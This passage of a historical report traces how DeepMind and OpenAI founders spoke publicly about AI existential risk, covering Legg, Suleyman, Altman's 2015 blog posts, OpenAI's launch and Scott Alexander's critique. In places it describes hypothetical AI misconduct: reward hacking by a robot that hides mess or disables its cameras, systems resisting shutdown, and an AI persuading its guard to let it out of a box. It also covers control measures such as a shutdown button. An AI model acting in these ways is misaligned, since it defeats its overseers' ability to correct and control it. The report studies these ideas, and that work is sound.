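Business Insider's *Google Has An Internal Committee To Discuss Its Fears* (2014) paraphrased Legg even more loosely. It reported, just over ten months after the sale, that Legg "thinks the team's advances could be what finishes off the human race". Legg had said nothing about DeepMind's own advances, and the article does not mention that the interview was three years old. It also quotes Hassabis's Atari line, so Legg appeared alarmed and Hassabis calm, though Legg was no longer giving interviews of this kind.

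After the sale, someone on LessWrong asked Legg for a follow-up, partly to learn whether his opinion of the risk had changed since 2011. Legg replied that DeepMind was not doing any media at the time. Three years later, NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, a summary of a January 2017 Business Insider profile, said that he gave far fewer talks and quotes than his co-founders. It also relied on the 2011 interview for his views on risk. Legg had signed the Edge essay and the open letter in 2015, but both were carefully worded group statements.

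Legg's work is better evidence that he still took the problem seriously. According to NZEDGE's summary, he led DeepMind's research on AI safety, which had recently included a "big red button" for turning off machines that behave in ways people don't want. The button is a direct response to the argument that a capable system will resist being switched off.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, told its supporters in early 2014 that Legg took AI risks "quite seriously" but was far from the only safety-conscious person at DeepMind. Legg was just the one who had written most about the risks.

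### Teaching machines by comparing clips

In June 2017 Legg and five other researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI, which otherwise competed, published a paper on reinforcement learning. In the New York Times article *Teaching A.I. Systems to Behave Themselves*, Metz (2017) described this method as learning "through extreme trial and error". A programmer specifies a reward, and the machine learns which actions earn it. This works well when the reward is a game score, but it's hard to write a formula that rewards scrambling an egg properly. A rough formula may produce a machine that scores well but does the wrong thing, as in the paperclip story.

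*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way for a machine to learn the reward from people. The agent acts at random at first. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and says which is better. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to assign rewards that fit these judgments, and the agent learns to earn as much predicted reward as it can. The person continues to compare new clips as the agent improves during training.

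If A and B are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the predictor gives the chance that a person prefers the first as

exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B)).

Equal totals give a probability of 50 per cent, and a one-point lead gives about 73 per cent. Chess ratings similarly convert a gap in points into a chance of winning. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, because they sometimes get even easy comparisons wrong.

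On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agent made substantial progress on most of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. On the driving game Enduro, it beat a standard agent trained on the real score, since the human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking, even when it didn't add to the score.

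The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious formula. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. At the American minimum wage, roughly 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36, compared with $25 for the computing.

These are small experiments. Each result with real human judges on the standard tasks comes from a single run, and the researchers judged the backflips themselves. They also reported that when they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

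Christiano and colleagues connect this work to long-term risk in the paper's introduction. They say that the difficulty of specifying rewards underlies recent concerns about misalignment, a gap between what people value and what a machine pursues, and they cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They write that conveying people's real objectives to a machine would be "a significant step towards addressing these concerns". The claim was rightly modest, because the method works only if a person can tell good behaviour from bad. People could judge a backflip but struggled with Q*bert, and they might do much worse with the plans of a superintelligence.

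Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher and another co-author, described the thinking behind such research a few weeks later. According to jefftk's *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he thought the most valuable safety work also helps to solve present-day problems, and that people can pursue it like any other machine learning. That October, he and Sutskever wrote a Wall Street Journal article, *Protecting Against AI’s Existential Threat*, presenting the idea of teaching machines to keep human interests in mind (Sutskever and Amodei, 2017).

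The experiments also gave Legg a way out of the chicken-and-egg problem he had described in 2011. He could now test safety methods on systems that DeepMind and OpenAI already had, instead of analysing an unknown AGI in the abstract. The following year, he and several DeepMind colleagues made learned rewards the basis of a longer research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues). The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and companies later used it to train language models to follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites papers from this line of work.

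### Suleyman and the "distraction"

Suleyman made his best-known remark about long-term AI risk on 5 June 2015, at a Bloomberg conference on AI in London. He said that existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues" and had "completely overshadowed the debate". Mizroch (2015) reported the remark in *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic* for The Wall Street Journal.

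The report's opening makes Suleyman sound more dismissive than he was. It says that Google's researchers find anyone who talks about AI destroying humanity "preposterous", but in the quotation further down, he applies that word to spending time on "consciousness and robot rights". Mizroch also credits him with a joke that people used to complain that AI had failed and now complain that it has succeeded. Hassabis and his co-founders had attributed the joke to Peter Norvig, a Google colleague, in their Edge essay that January.

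Suleyman thought the publicity was drawing attention away from AI's potential to help with hunger, global warming and inequality. According to Business Insider's *Google: The artificial intelligence we're working on won't destroy humanity*, he spent several minutes on slides of impending natural disasters, which he considered more urgent.

If Suleyman was objecting only to the amount of attention the risk received, his view was compatible with what his co-founders said. Someone can believe that AI may threaten humanity and still think the press covers that threat too much. Legg thought in 2011 that too few people were aware of the risk, but that was before Hawking and Musk made headlines. Hassabis, like Suleyman, was impatient with talk of *Terminator*.

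Suleyman went further, though, and described AI as a tool "that we control and that we direct, whose capabilities we limit", like a washing machine or a tractor. Unlike a tractor, the general intelligence that DeepMind was trying to build might outwit its users, and it was unclear whether anyone could limit it. Legg had imagined a machine deciding to get rid of people, and three months after Suleyman's talk Hassabis told the BBC that he worried about unintended effects. Suleyman may have been describing how DeepMind meant to build AI, a goal his colleagues shared, but if he meant that AI would inevitably be like this, he was contradicting at least Legg.

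The audience also had little way of checking who was in control. Suleyman would not say who sat on Google's ethics board, how Google chose them or what powers they would have. He said that three or four people were focused on ethics so far and that "we will make it public in due course". When someone asked why the board was secret, he said he completely agreed with the objection and had raised it himself with Google's co-founder, Larry Page. He added that "fundamentally we remain a corporation".

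He sounded much like Hassabis on timing. Android Authority's *DeepMind CEO* reports him saying at the Disrupt London conference that general AI was still a long way off, which became "decades" in the headline. The article mistakenly gives him Hassabis's title of CEO, so it's poor evidence for his exact words. He also lectured in Oxford on the "ethical stewardship" of AI in June 2016, but the announcement, Oxford Neuroscience's *Bellwether Lecture* (2016), said the lecture wouldn't be filmed because of its subject matter.

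DeepMind itself treated nearer problems and existential risk as compatible concerns. In October 2017 it set up a research unit, Ethics & Society, and wrote in its launch post that society's "priorities and concerns" must shape AI (DeepMind, 2017). The unit's six outside fellows included Bostrom, two economists and a former climate negotiator, according to a notice of the New York Post's *Google creates ethics team to stop our future robot overlords* (2017).

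In 2023, after he had left DeepMind, Suleyman still called the existential threat a "completely bonkers distraction" and said there were "like 101 more practical issues" to discuss, as Confino (2023) reported in *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*. He was promoting *The Coming Wave*, a book that takes the dangers of AI seriously. At the event described in Intelligence Squared's *The Coming Wave*, he argued that the world was unprepared for dangers including autonomous weapons and engineered pathogens. Legg had ranked an engineered pathogen a close second to AI in 2011, so the two men's lists of dangers overlapped more than their language suggests.

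## What did Sam Altman and OpenAI say in public before and after the launch?

Altman was blunter in public than any of DeepMind's founders. In early 2015 he wrote on his blog that a superhuman machine might kill everyone, and he asked governments to regulate the people trying to build one. When he helped launch OpenAI that December, the announcement mentioned neither extinction nor regulation. OpenAI kept its language about danger mild for the next two years, but Altman's blog post of December 2017 was in some ways as stark as the one from early 2015.

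### Why Altman feared superhuman machines

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence, or SMI, was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He used SMI to mean much the same as superintelligence. He preferred "machine" to "artificial" because he thought "artificial" implied something unreal or not very good.

Altman ranked SMI first because of how much it could destroy. He thought an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate was more certain to happen, but doubted that it would kill "every human in the universe". He added that people already feared most of the other big threats. Legg had ranked the same two dangers in the same order in 2011.

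Altman thought superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) was less likely to wipe people out from malice than because it "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and was pursuing some other goal, as in Bostrom's paperclip story. He compared this to people washing their hands without wishing the bacteria any ill. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the topic.

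Altman added that programmers usually give a learning program a "fitness function", a score for it to raise. He thought someone would eventually try the goal "survive and reproduce", and that even if nobody did, survival would help a program reach many other goals. He had also learned as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory that programs "often achieve their fitness function in unpredicted ways".

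Altman was not sure that humanity could survive superhuman machine intelligence, and wrote that "it may not be possible". One of his favourite explanations for the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has detected alien life, was that intelligent species always build machines that wipe them out and then hide. This guess adds little to his case, because any other explanation of the paradox would also fit the lack of detections. He also didn't address the doubts that GiveWell listed that year, such as the possibility that advanced AI would not be an agent with goals.

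### What he said about timing

Altman declined to say when superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) would arrive. He said most people in the field felt it was "many, many years away", and he agreed that it was "probably still somewhat far away". But he thought it was hard to have a strong opinion on whether it would take ten years or a hundred.

He gave several reasons for this. People tend to redefine intelligence whenever a program masters something, as they did with chess, so progress looks smaller than it is. Nobody understands how human intelligence works, so nobody can measure how far AI is from matching it. Human brains look much like chimpanzee brains but do far more, which suggested to him that intelligence might emerge from a few simple algorithms and a lot of computing power. "We could be completely off track, or we could be one algorithm away", he wrote. He conceded that the previous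 40 years had brought little progress on the parts that seemed hardest, such as learning and creativity.

Altman also claimed that machine intelligence follows a "double exponential function". An ordinary exponential doubles at a steady pace, as in 2, 4, 8, 16. In a double exponential, the exponent grows exponentially, as in 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. He reasoned that human-written programs and computing power were improving exponentially and that self-improving software would too. But multiplying exponential trends gives only a faster ordinary exponential. Double exponential growth requires a machine whose improvements increase its own rate of improvement, so the claim depends on the intelligence explosion that Good described, and Altman didn't show that one would happen. He acknowledged that the change might be gradual enough for people barely to notice it.

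In the second post he was a little more definite, writing that SMI was "probably still decades away". In a footnote he suggested a way to guess, using the human brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses (the connections between nerve cells) and assuming that the average cell fires five times a second. He didn't multiply the figures, but they give 500 trillion signals a second. If a computer needs only one operation for each signal, that is half the petaflop that Legg had expected desktop computers to reach by the early 2020s, though a computer may need many more. On these figures, computing power was unlikely to delay SMI for decades, so his forecast must have rested mainly on the missing algorithms. He noted that machines were still weak at unsupervised learning, which means learning from unlabelled data.

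Hassabis was also saying "decades" in early 2015, but to reassure people. Altman listed the long timescale as one reason people were neglecting a threat that "we will face ... at some point". He ended the first post by criticizing people who agree that SMI would be very dangerous but think it will never happen or is "definitely very far off", which he called "sloppy, dangerous thinking". The two posts are consistent, because Altman could think SMI was probably decades away and still object to people who were sure it was.

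### The five regulatory proposals

In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman complained that people had talked a lot about the dangers and very little about what to do. He wanted "the US government, and all other governments" to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence (SMI). VentureBeat presented this as an exception to his usual view that governments regulate technology too much. Altman explained that some regulation is "definitely a good thing when the survival of humanity is in question".

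Altman wanted the rules to cover people who might deliberately use machine intelligence to wreck financial markets or air traffic control, and developers who might build superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) and then find it "acting unpredictably". He thought the US would need a new agency, because the government had lost the trust of technology companies.

Altman's first proposal was that governments should monitor progress by looking for groups anywhere in the world that seemed to be training a powerful machine intelligence or getting help from one. Companies working on superhuman machine intelligence would also periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to reveal how they worked.

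The second was a set of safeguards against accidents, which would apply once a project passed some checkpoint. Developers might have to work only on computers not connected to a network, get a person's approval for each round of the software's self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. Altman was "not very optimistic" that these would stop anything beyond honest errors, because "humans will always be the weak link". He cited a thought experiment in which an AI locked in a box persuades its guard to let it out.

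Altman's third proposal was to set operating rules for the first SMI. The rules would forbid it to harm humanity directly or indirectly, a requirement he took from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. They would also require it to look for other SMIs under development but do nothing about them, and otherwise to have "no effect on the world". A company would have little reason to spend a fortune on a machine that could only detect other SMIs. The ban on harm also assumes a solution to the control problem, and Altman admitted that "we currently don't know how to implement any of this".

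Altman's last two recommendations were that governments should give a lot of money to groups that followed the rules, especially those doing safety research, and should find a longer-term way for people to live safely alongside SMI. He thought the most optimistic version of this was some kind of merger between humans and machines, but said nobody had to work it out yet.

Altman argued from an investor's perspective that the rules might work because most venture capital firms and large companies don't want to break major laws. He thought superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) was more likely to come from a well-funded group, probably with American companies involved, than from "a lone wolf in a garage". He also thought "a little bit of regulation" would not make the US lose its lead. That is more plausible for his milder proposals than for his second, because isolated computers and human approval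 of every improvement could slow a project a great deal. He said the list was not specific enough and was meant to start a conversation.

Altman also wrote that superhuman machine intelligence could solve many of humanity's serious problems, but "in my opinion it is not the default case".

### The end of the world and great companies

Altman put the same view more flippantly in an interview at Airbnb's Open Air conference that June. He said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be some great companies first, according to a Business Insider report quoted in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015).

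Altman seems to have believed both halves of the line, though it sounds like a joke and he was speaking to a technology audience as the head of a firm that funds start-ups. He also said that in President Obama's place he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. Galef calculated that this was about ten thousand times the size of the Future of Life Institute's grant programme. Altman added that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. Less than two weeks before Galef's report, he had privately suggested an AI laboratory to Musk.

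### What the launch announcement contained

Brockman and Sutskever described the danger in one sentence of the December announcement, writing that the benefits of human-level AI were hard to fathom and that the damage it could do to society "if built or used incorrectly" was just as hard to imagine. "Built or used" covers both kinds of harm that Altman wanted to regulate, accidents and misuse. A reader already thinking of extinction could take the sentence to include it.

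The public would have learned much less about long-term AI risk from OpenAI's launch announcement than from Altman's blog. Altman had written about the survival of humanity, whereas Brockman and Sutskever wrote in the announcement about damage to society. They expected AI to reach human performance "on virtually every intellectual task", but only "in the extreme case", and they did not mention machines that surpass human performance, improve themselves or have goals that conflict with people's. They treated the benefits and the harm as equally hard to imagine, while Altman thought a good outcome was not the default.

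The proposed remedy had also changed. Altman had asked for government regulation, which Brockman and Sutskever didn't mention in the announcement. They instead wanted a leading research institution that would put "a good outcome for all" ahead of its own interests, and hoped OpenAI would become one. This assumes that the builder's character matters most, but Altman's accident case was partly about well-meaning builders whose machine does something they didn't expect.

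The founders were less reassuring than Hassabis about timing, though. They wrote that AI's "surprising history" made it "hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach". They did not estimate a number of decades or call the danger distant, but they also gave no reason for urgency, so a reader could find the uncertainty either reassuring or worrying.

Only some reporters noticed the sentence about harm. The Next Web quoted it to help explain why OpenAI existed. Fortune focused on the companies that dominated AI research, and described OpenAI's creators as worried about commercial interests guiding the work. Future Timeline (2015), a predictions website, said many of OpenAI's employees and board members, especially Musk, had spoken openly about existential risk. People who followed the subject could therefore know about that concern even though the founders had left it out.

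OpenAI has since removed the word "safely" from its launch announcement, where it was the only reference to safety. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reposted the original text for the Future of Life Institute on launch day. In her copy, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Future Timeline quoted the same wording that month. On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It is unclear when OpenAI made the change, and an editor may have been tidying an awkward phrase.

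### How the founders drafted it

The emails from the weeks before the launch are mostly about whom to attract. On 22 November Brockman sent Musk an early draft of the post and wrote that it was "mostly important that our messaging appeals to the research community", or at least the part of it they wanted to hire. He hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". A post like Altman's could have put off many of the researchers he wanted to recruit.

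Brockman told Musk that he didn't want "to pull any punches" in the draft and would be comfortable with "a stronger message if it feels right". He may have meant a stronger message about danger or about the companies that dominated the field. The email links to the draft but doesn't include its text, so it's unclear which he meant.

Musk replied within two hours that he would rather appeal "a bit more to the general public", because there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed". He suggested a longer, more technical version for recruits. He also wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending.

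In *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field described for The Verge emails, made public through Musk's lawsuit, in which Musk and Altman discussed what to call OpenAI. Musk's first idea was "Freemind", to contrast with what he saw as DeepMind's wish to control everything. Altman suggested "Axon" or something related to the computer scientist Alan Turing. Musk liked the Turing idea if the name didn't "sound too ominous", but he wanted to avoid any link to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, because that "sounds too much like we are replacing humans".

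In the same exchange Musk explained why he would give the laboratory time that his other companies needed. He wrote that "action should follow belief" if he really thought AI might be the "biggest near-term existential threat". So he was choosing a name that would not frighten people, even though his own fear of AI was his reason for joining. This isn't necessarily dishonest, since he had told the public about his fear many times and a company name is a poor place for a warning.

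On 8 December Musk and Altman each wrote a version of the opening paragraphs. Musk wanted to ensure that the power of digital intelligence was "not overly concentrated". About an hour later, Altman wrote that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". Neither mentioned safety or danger. Field thought the published text stayed fairly close to Musk's draft, but it left out the remarks about concentrated power and added the word "safely". It also replaced an admission that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" with the statement that "the work is difficult".

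Altman's version of the introduction to OpenAI matters most for judging whether he had changed his mind. In early 2015, writing alone, he said that superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) might kill everyone. His December introduction did not mention danger, but he was editing a recruitment notice that Musk had drafted, and Brockman and Sutskever dealt with harm later in the text.

### Safety becomes part of the mission

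OpenAI began to use the word "safe" more often in 2016. Its post on technical goals, dated 20 June, gave its mission as "to build safe AI" and to spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible (OpenAI, 2016). SiliconANGLE's *Musk’s OpenAI plans on building a household robot and AI agent* (2016) credits the post to Sutskever, Brockman, Altman and Musk. They did not explain what would make AI unsafe, but they planned to measure progress by how well an agent "can achieve its user's intended goal". This measure treats safety as part of making a system work, because a machine that cleverly pursued the wrong goal would score badly.

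OpenAI used similar language in its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed. The non-profit wanted "to help the world build safe AI technology" because it thought AI would "help shape the 21st century".

The next day Brockman and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, introduced a paper that OpenAI had helped to write with two universities and Google Brain, Google's other main AI research group. In OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), they called the paper's problems "very practical" and described safety as "preventing accidents", which they explained as "ensuring that AI systems do what people actually want them to do". They said many researchers had wondered how much safety work anyone could do yet.

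*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. If it earns points for a tidy room, it might cover the mess or switch off its own cameras, which the paper called reward hacking. It might have to act sensibly when its owners can rarely check its work. While experimenting with ways to clean, it might put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Habits that are safe in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

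The vase is harder to protect than it looks. A programmer could subtract points for breaking it, but there are too many other things to list. The programmer might instead penalise all change, by measuring the distance

d(s_i, s_0)

between the present state of the room, s_i, and its state at the start, s_0. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the robot would then resist every change, including changes that other people make. It would be better to compare the room with what it would have been like if the robot had done nothing. But a robot that is carrying a heavy box may cause an accident by suddenly doing nothing.

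The researchers also considered penalising a robot for having too much influence. One existing measure, called empowerment, measures how precisely an agent can control what happens next. A button that cuts the power to a million homes has two settings, so it counts as one bit of empowerment, the same as a light switch. Empowerment doesn't reflect the size of the effect, which is what people would care about.

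The robot breaks the vase because its goal leaves the vase out, and Altman's SMI kills people for the same reason. Amodei and colleagues wrote that a goal covering only one aspect of the world may express "indifference" to the rest, and they also mentioned research on machines that prevent people from shutting them down. But they thought "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents usefully, and that invoking them could lead to speculation that "lacks precision", as some critics had complained. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah 2016), Chris Olah, one of the two lead authors, also called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

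Dario Amodei read drafts of Altman's 2015 blog posts, which were among the starkest public warnings about superintelligence in the period. Altman thanked him first, with the words "especially Dario", and also thanked Muehlhauser of MIRI and Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell. Sixteen months later, while at Google Brain, Amodei helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", one of the calmest accounts of the same problem. He may not have agreed with everything in the posts, but his help with them suggests that the paper's calm tone did not reflect a lack of concern about superintelligence.

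The calm version had a practical advantage, because researchers could experiment on a cleaning robot but had no superintelligence to test. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, welcomed the paper for the Future of Life Institute as relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. The risk was that readers might notice only its near-term relevance. Safeguards that work on a weak machine may also fail on one clever enough to get around them, and the paper's examples do not show whether they would.

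OpenAI also revived Altman's first regulatory proposal in a different form. *Special projects*, OpenAI's list of problems for which it wanted to hire experts, began with detecting whether anyone was using "a covert breakthrough AI system in the world". Altman had wanted governments to do this, but OpenAI was now inviting machine learning researchers to try it.

### Sutskever, Brockman and Musk

In its 2015 announcement, OpenAI had treated human-level AI as an extreme case. By the time it had 60 full-time staff, probably in the second half of 2017, its language about the technology had become much bolder. On its mission page, it called AGI "the most significant technology ever created by humans" and said its aim was to find "the path to safe artificial general intelligence".

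Sutskever went further in public than the joint texts did. In October 2017, he and Amodei wrote a Wall Street Journal article that appeared under a headline about AI's "existential threat". The phrase may not have been theirs, since newspapers usually choose their own headlines, but OpenAI's research director was at least raising the subject with a general audience.

In March 2019, after the period this report covers, Brockman and Sutskever named specific dangers in *The OpenAI Mission*, a post on Brockman's blog. They compared AGI to "a hyper-effective company" that could do great good or, without proper checks, the kind of damage that tobacco and logging companies do. They worried about AGI "pursuing goals misspecified by its operator", about malicious people taking control of it, and about an economy that grows without making anyone's life better. The first of these is the paperclip problem.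 They still did not mention extinction. They also wrote that it was hard to know how far away AGI was, which had been OpenAI's position since the launch.

Musk was less restrained. At Asilomar, while he was co-chair of OpenAI, he spoke of the end of civilisation. He expressed similar alarm in private emails. When he asked Nvidia's chief executive for an early supercomputer in April 2016, he described OpenAI's goal as "developing safe AGI" and added "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

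Yet Musk could also write in OpenAI's style. That same month, a New York Times journalist asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who had called his fears "hysterical". Musk drafted a reply for his chief of staff, writing that every powerful technology is "a double-edged sword", that people should approach AI "with caution", and that no single company or person should control it. He concluded, "That is why we created OpenAI". Hassabis could have said most of this, except for Musk's remark that AI was arguably the most powerful technology of all.

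### The New Yorker profile and "The Merge"

In October 2016, The New Yorker published a long profile of Altman by Tad Friend, titled "Adding a Zero" in print and "Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny" online (Lashinsky, 2016, *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle*). The passage that got the most attention was about Altman's preparations for disaster. SFist (2016), a San Francisco news site, quoted him telling the staff of a start-up that he kept guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and "a big patch of land in Big Sur I can fly to".

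The main danger Altman described was a deadly synthetic virus, although SFist introduced the story as one about an AI apocalypse. He thought the release of such a virus had become possible after a Dutch laboratory modified bird flu. He then mentioned "A.I. that attacks us" and nuclear war over scarce resources as the other popular scenarios, and attributed them to friends who talk about the end of the world when they are drunk. Gas masks and antibiotics might help in a pandemic, but they would be useless against the machine in his 2015 post, which could kill "every human in the universe". He took AI seriously enough to include it, but it is hard to tell from the anecdote how likely he thought it was. "A.I. that attacks us" is also closer to *Terminator* than to the indifferent machine he had described on his blog.

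In December 2017, Altman wrote in *The Merge* that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess when humans and machines would merge, and that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. He thought the process had already begun, because phones and social media were shaping what people did and felt through algorithms that no single person understood. He said he had become "extremely addicted to the internet".

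Altman wrote that "superhuman AI is going to happen" unless humanity destroys itself first. He argued that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, "they are going to have conflict". He therefore thought a merge between humans and AI was "probably our best-case scenario". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. Without a merge, Altman wrote, humans might be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then "fade into an evolutionary tree branch".

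It's hard to tell what Altman was recommending. He wrote that a merge could mean electrodes in the brain, or "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". It isn't obvious that friendship with a chatbot would prevent a conflict between species. The Nation (2026) cited the post as evidence that Altman doesn't expect humanity to exist in its current form for long, and contrasted it with his assurance in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build tools and "not entities to replace them". That is a fair reading of what he expected in 2017, though he presented the merge as a way for people to survive.

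Altman thought all this would "probably" happen "sooner than most people think". He gave two reasons, exponential growth in hardware and exponential growth in the number of clever people working on AI, and again called the result a double exponential. As in 2015, the term was wrong, because multiplying two exponentials gives an ordinary exponential. He had better evidence from OpenAI, where the most surprising thing he had learned was how closely breakthroughs followed increases in computing power.

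### Whether Altman or OpenAI was more guarded

The difference is clearest when the wording from all three dates stands side by side.

| | *Machine intelligence, part 1* and *part 2*, early 2015 | OpenAI's launch post, December 2015 | *The Merge*, December 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | "hard to imagine how much it could damage society" | humans may "fade into an evolutionary tree branch" |
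| Timing | "probably still decades away" | "hard to predict" | "sooner than most people think" |
| Remedy | all governments "should regulate the development of SMI" | "a leading research institution" | "a successful merge" and "worldwide coordination" |

Altman remained open about the danger and its timing. He wrote less directly about death in 2017 than in 2015, but he still expected machines to displace people unless something prevented it, and he thought it would happen sooner than he had before. OpenAI's announcement was milder, which may be because several people wrote it together. Musk and Altman were the most outspoken of the founders on existential risk, yet within three days of the launch both were editing an introduction that didn't mention it. OpenAI did not stop either of them from speaking plainly elsewhere.

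The sample is small, however. Altman's blog posts are almost three years apart, and the New Yorker anecdote between them is ambiguous, so he may have been more careful in 2016 than his posts suggest. He also put his name to the June 2016 post on technical goals, which contains no warning, so it would be wrong to treat OpenAI's mild tone as something other people imposed on him.

Altman retreated on regulation. In early 2015 he had five proposals for governments and wanted a new agency. That June he was still discussing a "regulation letter" with Musk, which he planned to release once the laboratory was under way. By the end of 2017 he was asking "the entire world" to take the matter more seriously and to coordinate, but he didn't name a law, an agency or any duty for companies like his own. He made detailed requests for regulation again in 2023, when he testified to the US Senate.

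## Did the leaders believe that openness would make AI safer?

OpenAI's founders said publicly that their laboratory would reduce the danger from AI by sharing what it built, so that no single company or person controlled the most powerful AI. About three weeks after the launch, Hassabis told Musk in private that this plan might increase the danger. Sutskever then wrote to his colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote this so soon after the public claim that a change of mind probably doesn't explain the difference.

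### The case that Musk and Altman made to Steven Levy

Musk and Altman explained their reasoning in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over* (2015), published the day OpenAI launched. Brockman also took part, according to *OpenAI*, an article in the electronics magazine Elektor subtitled "Taming Superintelligence by Sharing It".

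Musk said that some people favoured many AIs and others a small number, and that "probably many is good". He wanted to tie AI to "individual human will" as far as possible. He also told Levy that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", because then no small group could have an "AI superpower". Bostrom later quoted this passage in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* as a statement of OpenAI's motives.

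Levy asked whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence. Altman expected that it would, but said it would be "open source and useable by everyone" instead of only by Google. He added that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone," and that other people could adapt the work without having to share their versions.

Levy then asked whether OpenAI would be empowering "Dr. Evil". Musk said the founders had debated this "quite a bit". Altman answered that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that "many, many AIs" would probably stop an occasional bad actor in the same way. He thought a single AI far more powerful than anything else would be worse, because nothing could counteract it if it went "off the rails" or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

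Altman's argument works only if the many AIs are about equally capable and defending against an attack is not much harder than launching one. It also requires most of the AIs to do what their owners want. Altman accepted that an AI might behave dangerously, but he relied on other AIs to stop it. Earlier that year he had written on his blog that a superhuman machine might kill everyone out of indifference. If the other AIs were just as indifferent, they would not protect people from it.

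### Scott Alexander's objection

Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogged under that pen name at Slate Star Codex, published a long reply. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) begins with a parable. Some rich and clever people in the 1920s worry that one country will monopolise uranium and therefore the atomic bomb. Their physicists invent a bomb that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T Ford, although a small mistake in building it destroys half the world. To prevent a monopoly, they post the instructions to every household, which makes an accident almost certain. Within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

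Alexander's first complaint was that Levy and Altman talked about who would "use" a superintelligence "as if it were a microwave". He doubted that anyone could. He joked that if Dr. Evil really could control the first superintelligence, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy", because any control at all was more than people had a right to expect.

Alexander therefore replaced the Dr. Evil scenario with a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first, and he would win a race from an even start because skipping the tests saves years. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give her enough of a lead to be careful. But if she publishes her discoveries as she goes, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the machine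 on while she is still testing, so the most careless developer determines how fast everyone moves.

This argument depends on a hard takeoff, in which AI improves very quickly. Alexander conceded that if AI improved slowly, many people would end up with similar systems and have time to correct them, and that OpenAI's model "makes the most sense" in that case. After a fast jump, the period in which everybody could own a useful, manageable AI might be too short to matter.

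He had several reasons to expect a fast jump. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, but humans went from spears to nuclear weapons in a few tens of thousands of years. He also suspected that researchers who could build something as intelligent as a cow might need only a larger network to reach human intelligence, and a still larger one to pass it. But most of the progress from spears to nuclear weapons came from people accumulating knowledge, with brains that hardly changed, so the comparison doesn't show that a slightly better brain produces a sudden leap.

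His argument also depends on safe AI being harder to build than unsafe AI. If the two took equal effort, Dr. Amoral would gain nothing by being careless. Alexander pointed out that software rarely does what its programmers meant the first time, and that Google Maps, after years of work by excellent engineers, still occasionally directed people off a cliff. Google can patch its maps, but a machine more capable than its makers might resist being patched. Tests on a cow-level system might not help much either, because a superhuman system would have many more options.

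The argument also assumes that Dr. Good is ahead. A careful team that is behind has no lead to lose by publishing, and might catch up by getting help from academics. Alexander partly accepted this at the end of his essay. He had heard from people in the field that several careless teams were moving faster than anyone expected, and he thought OpenAI might be "an act of desperation" by people who could see no better way to get ahead. He also exaggerated when he wrote that "the most careless person in the world" would set the pace, since that person would need a supercomputer.

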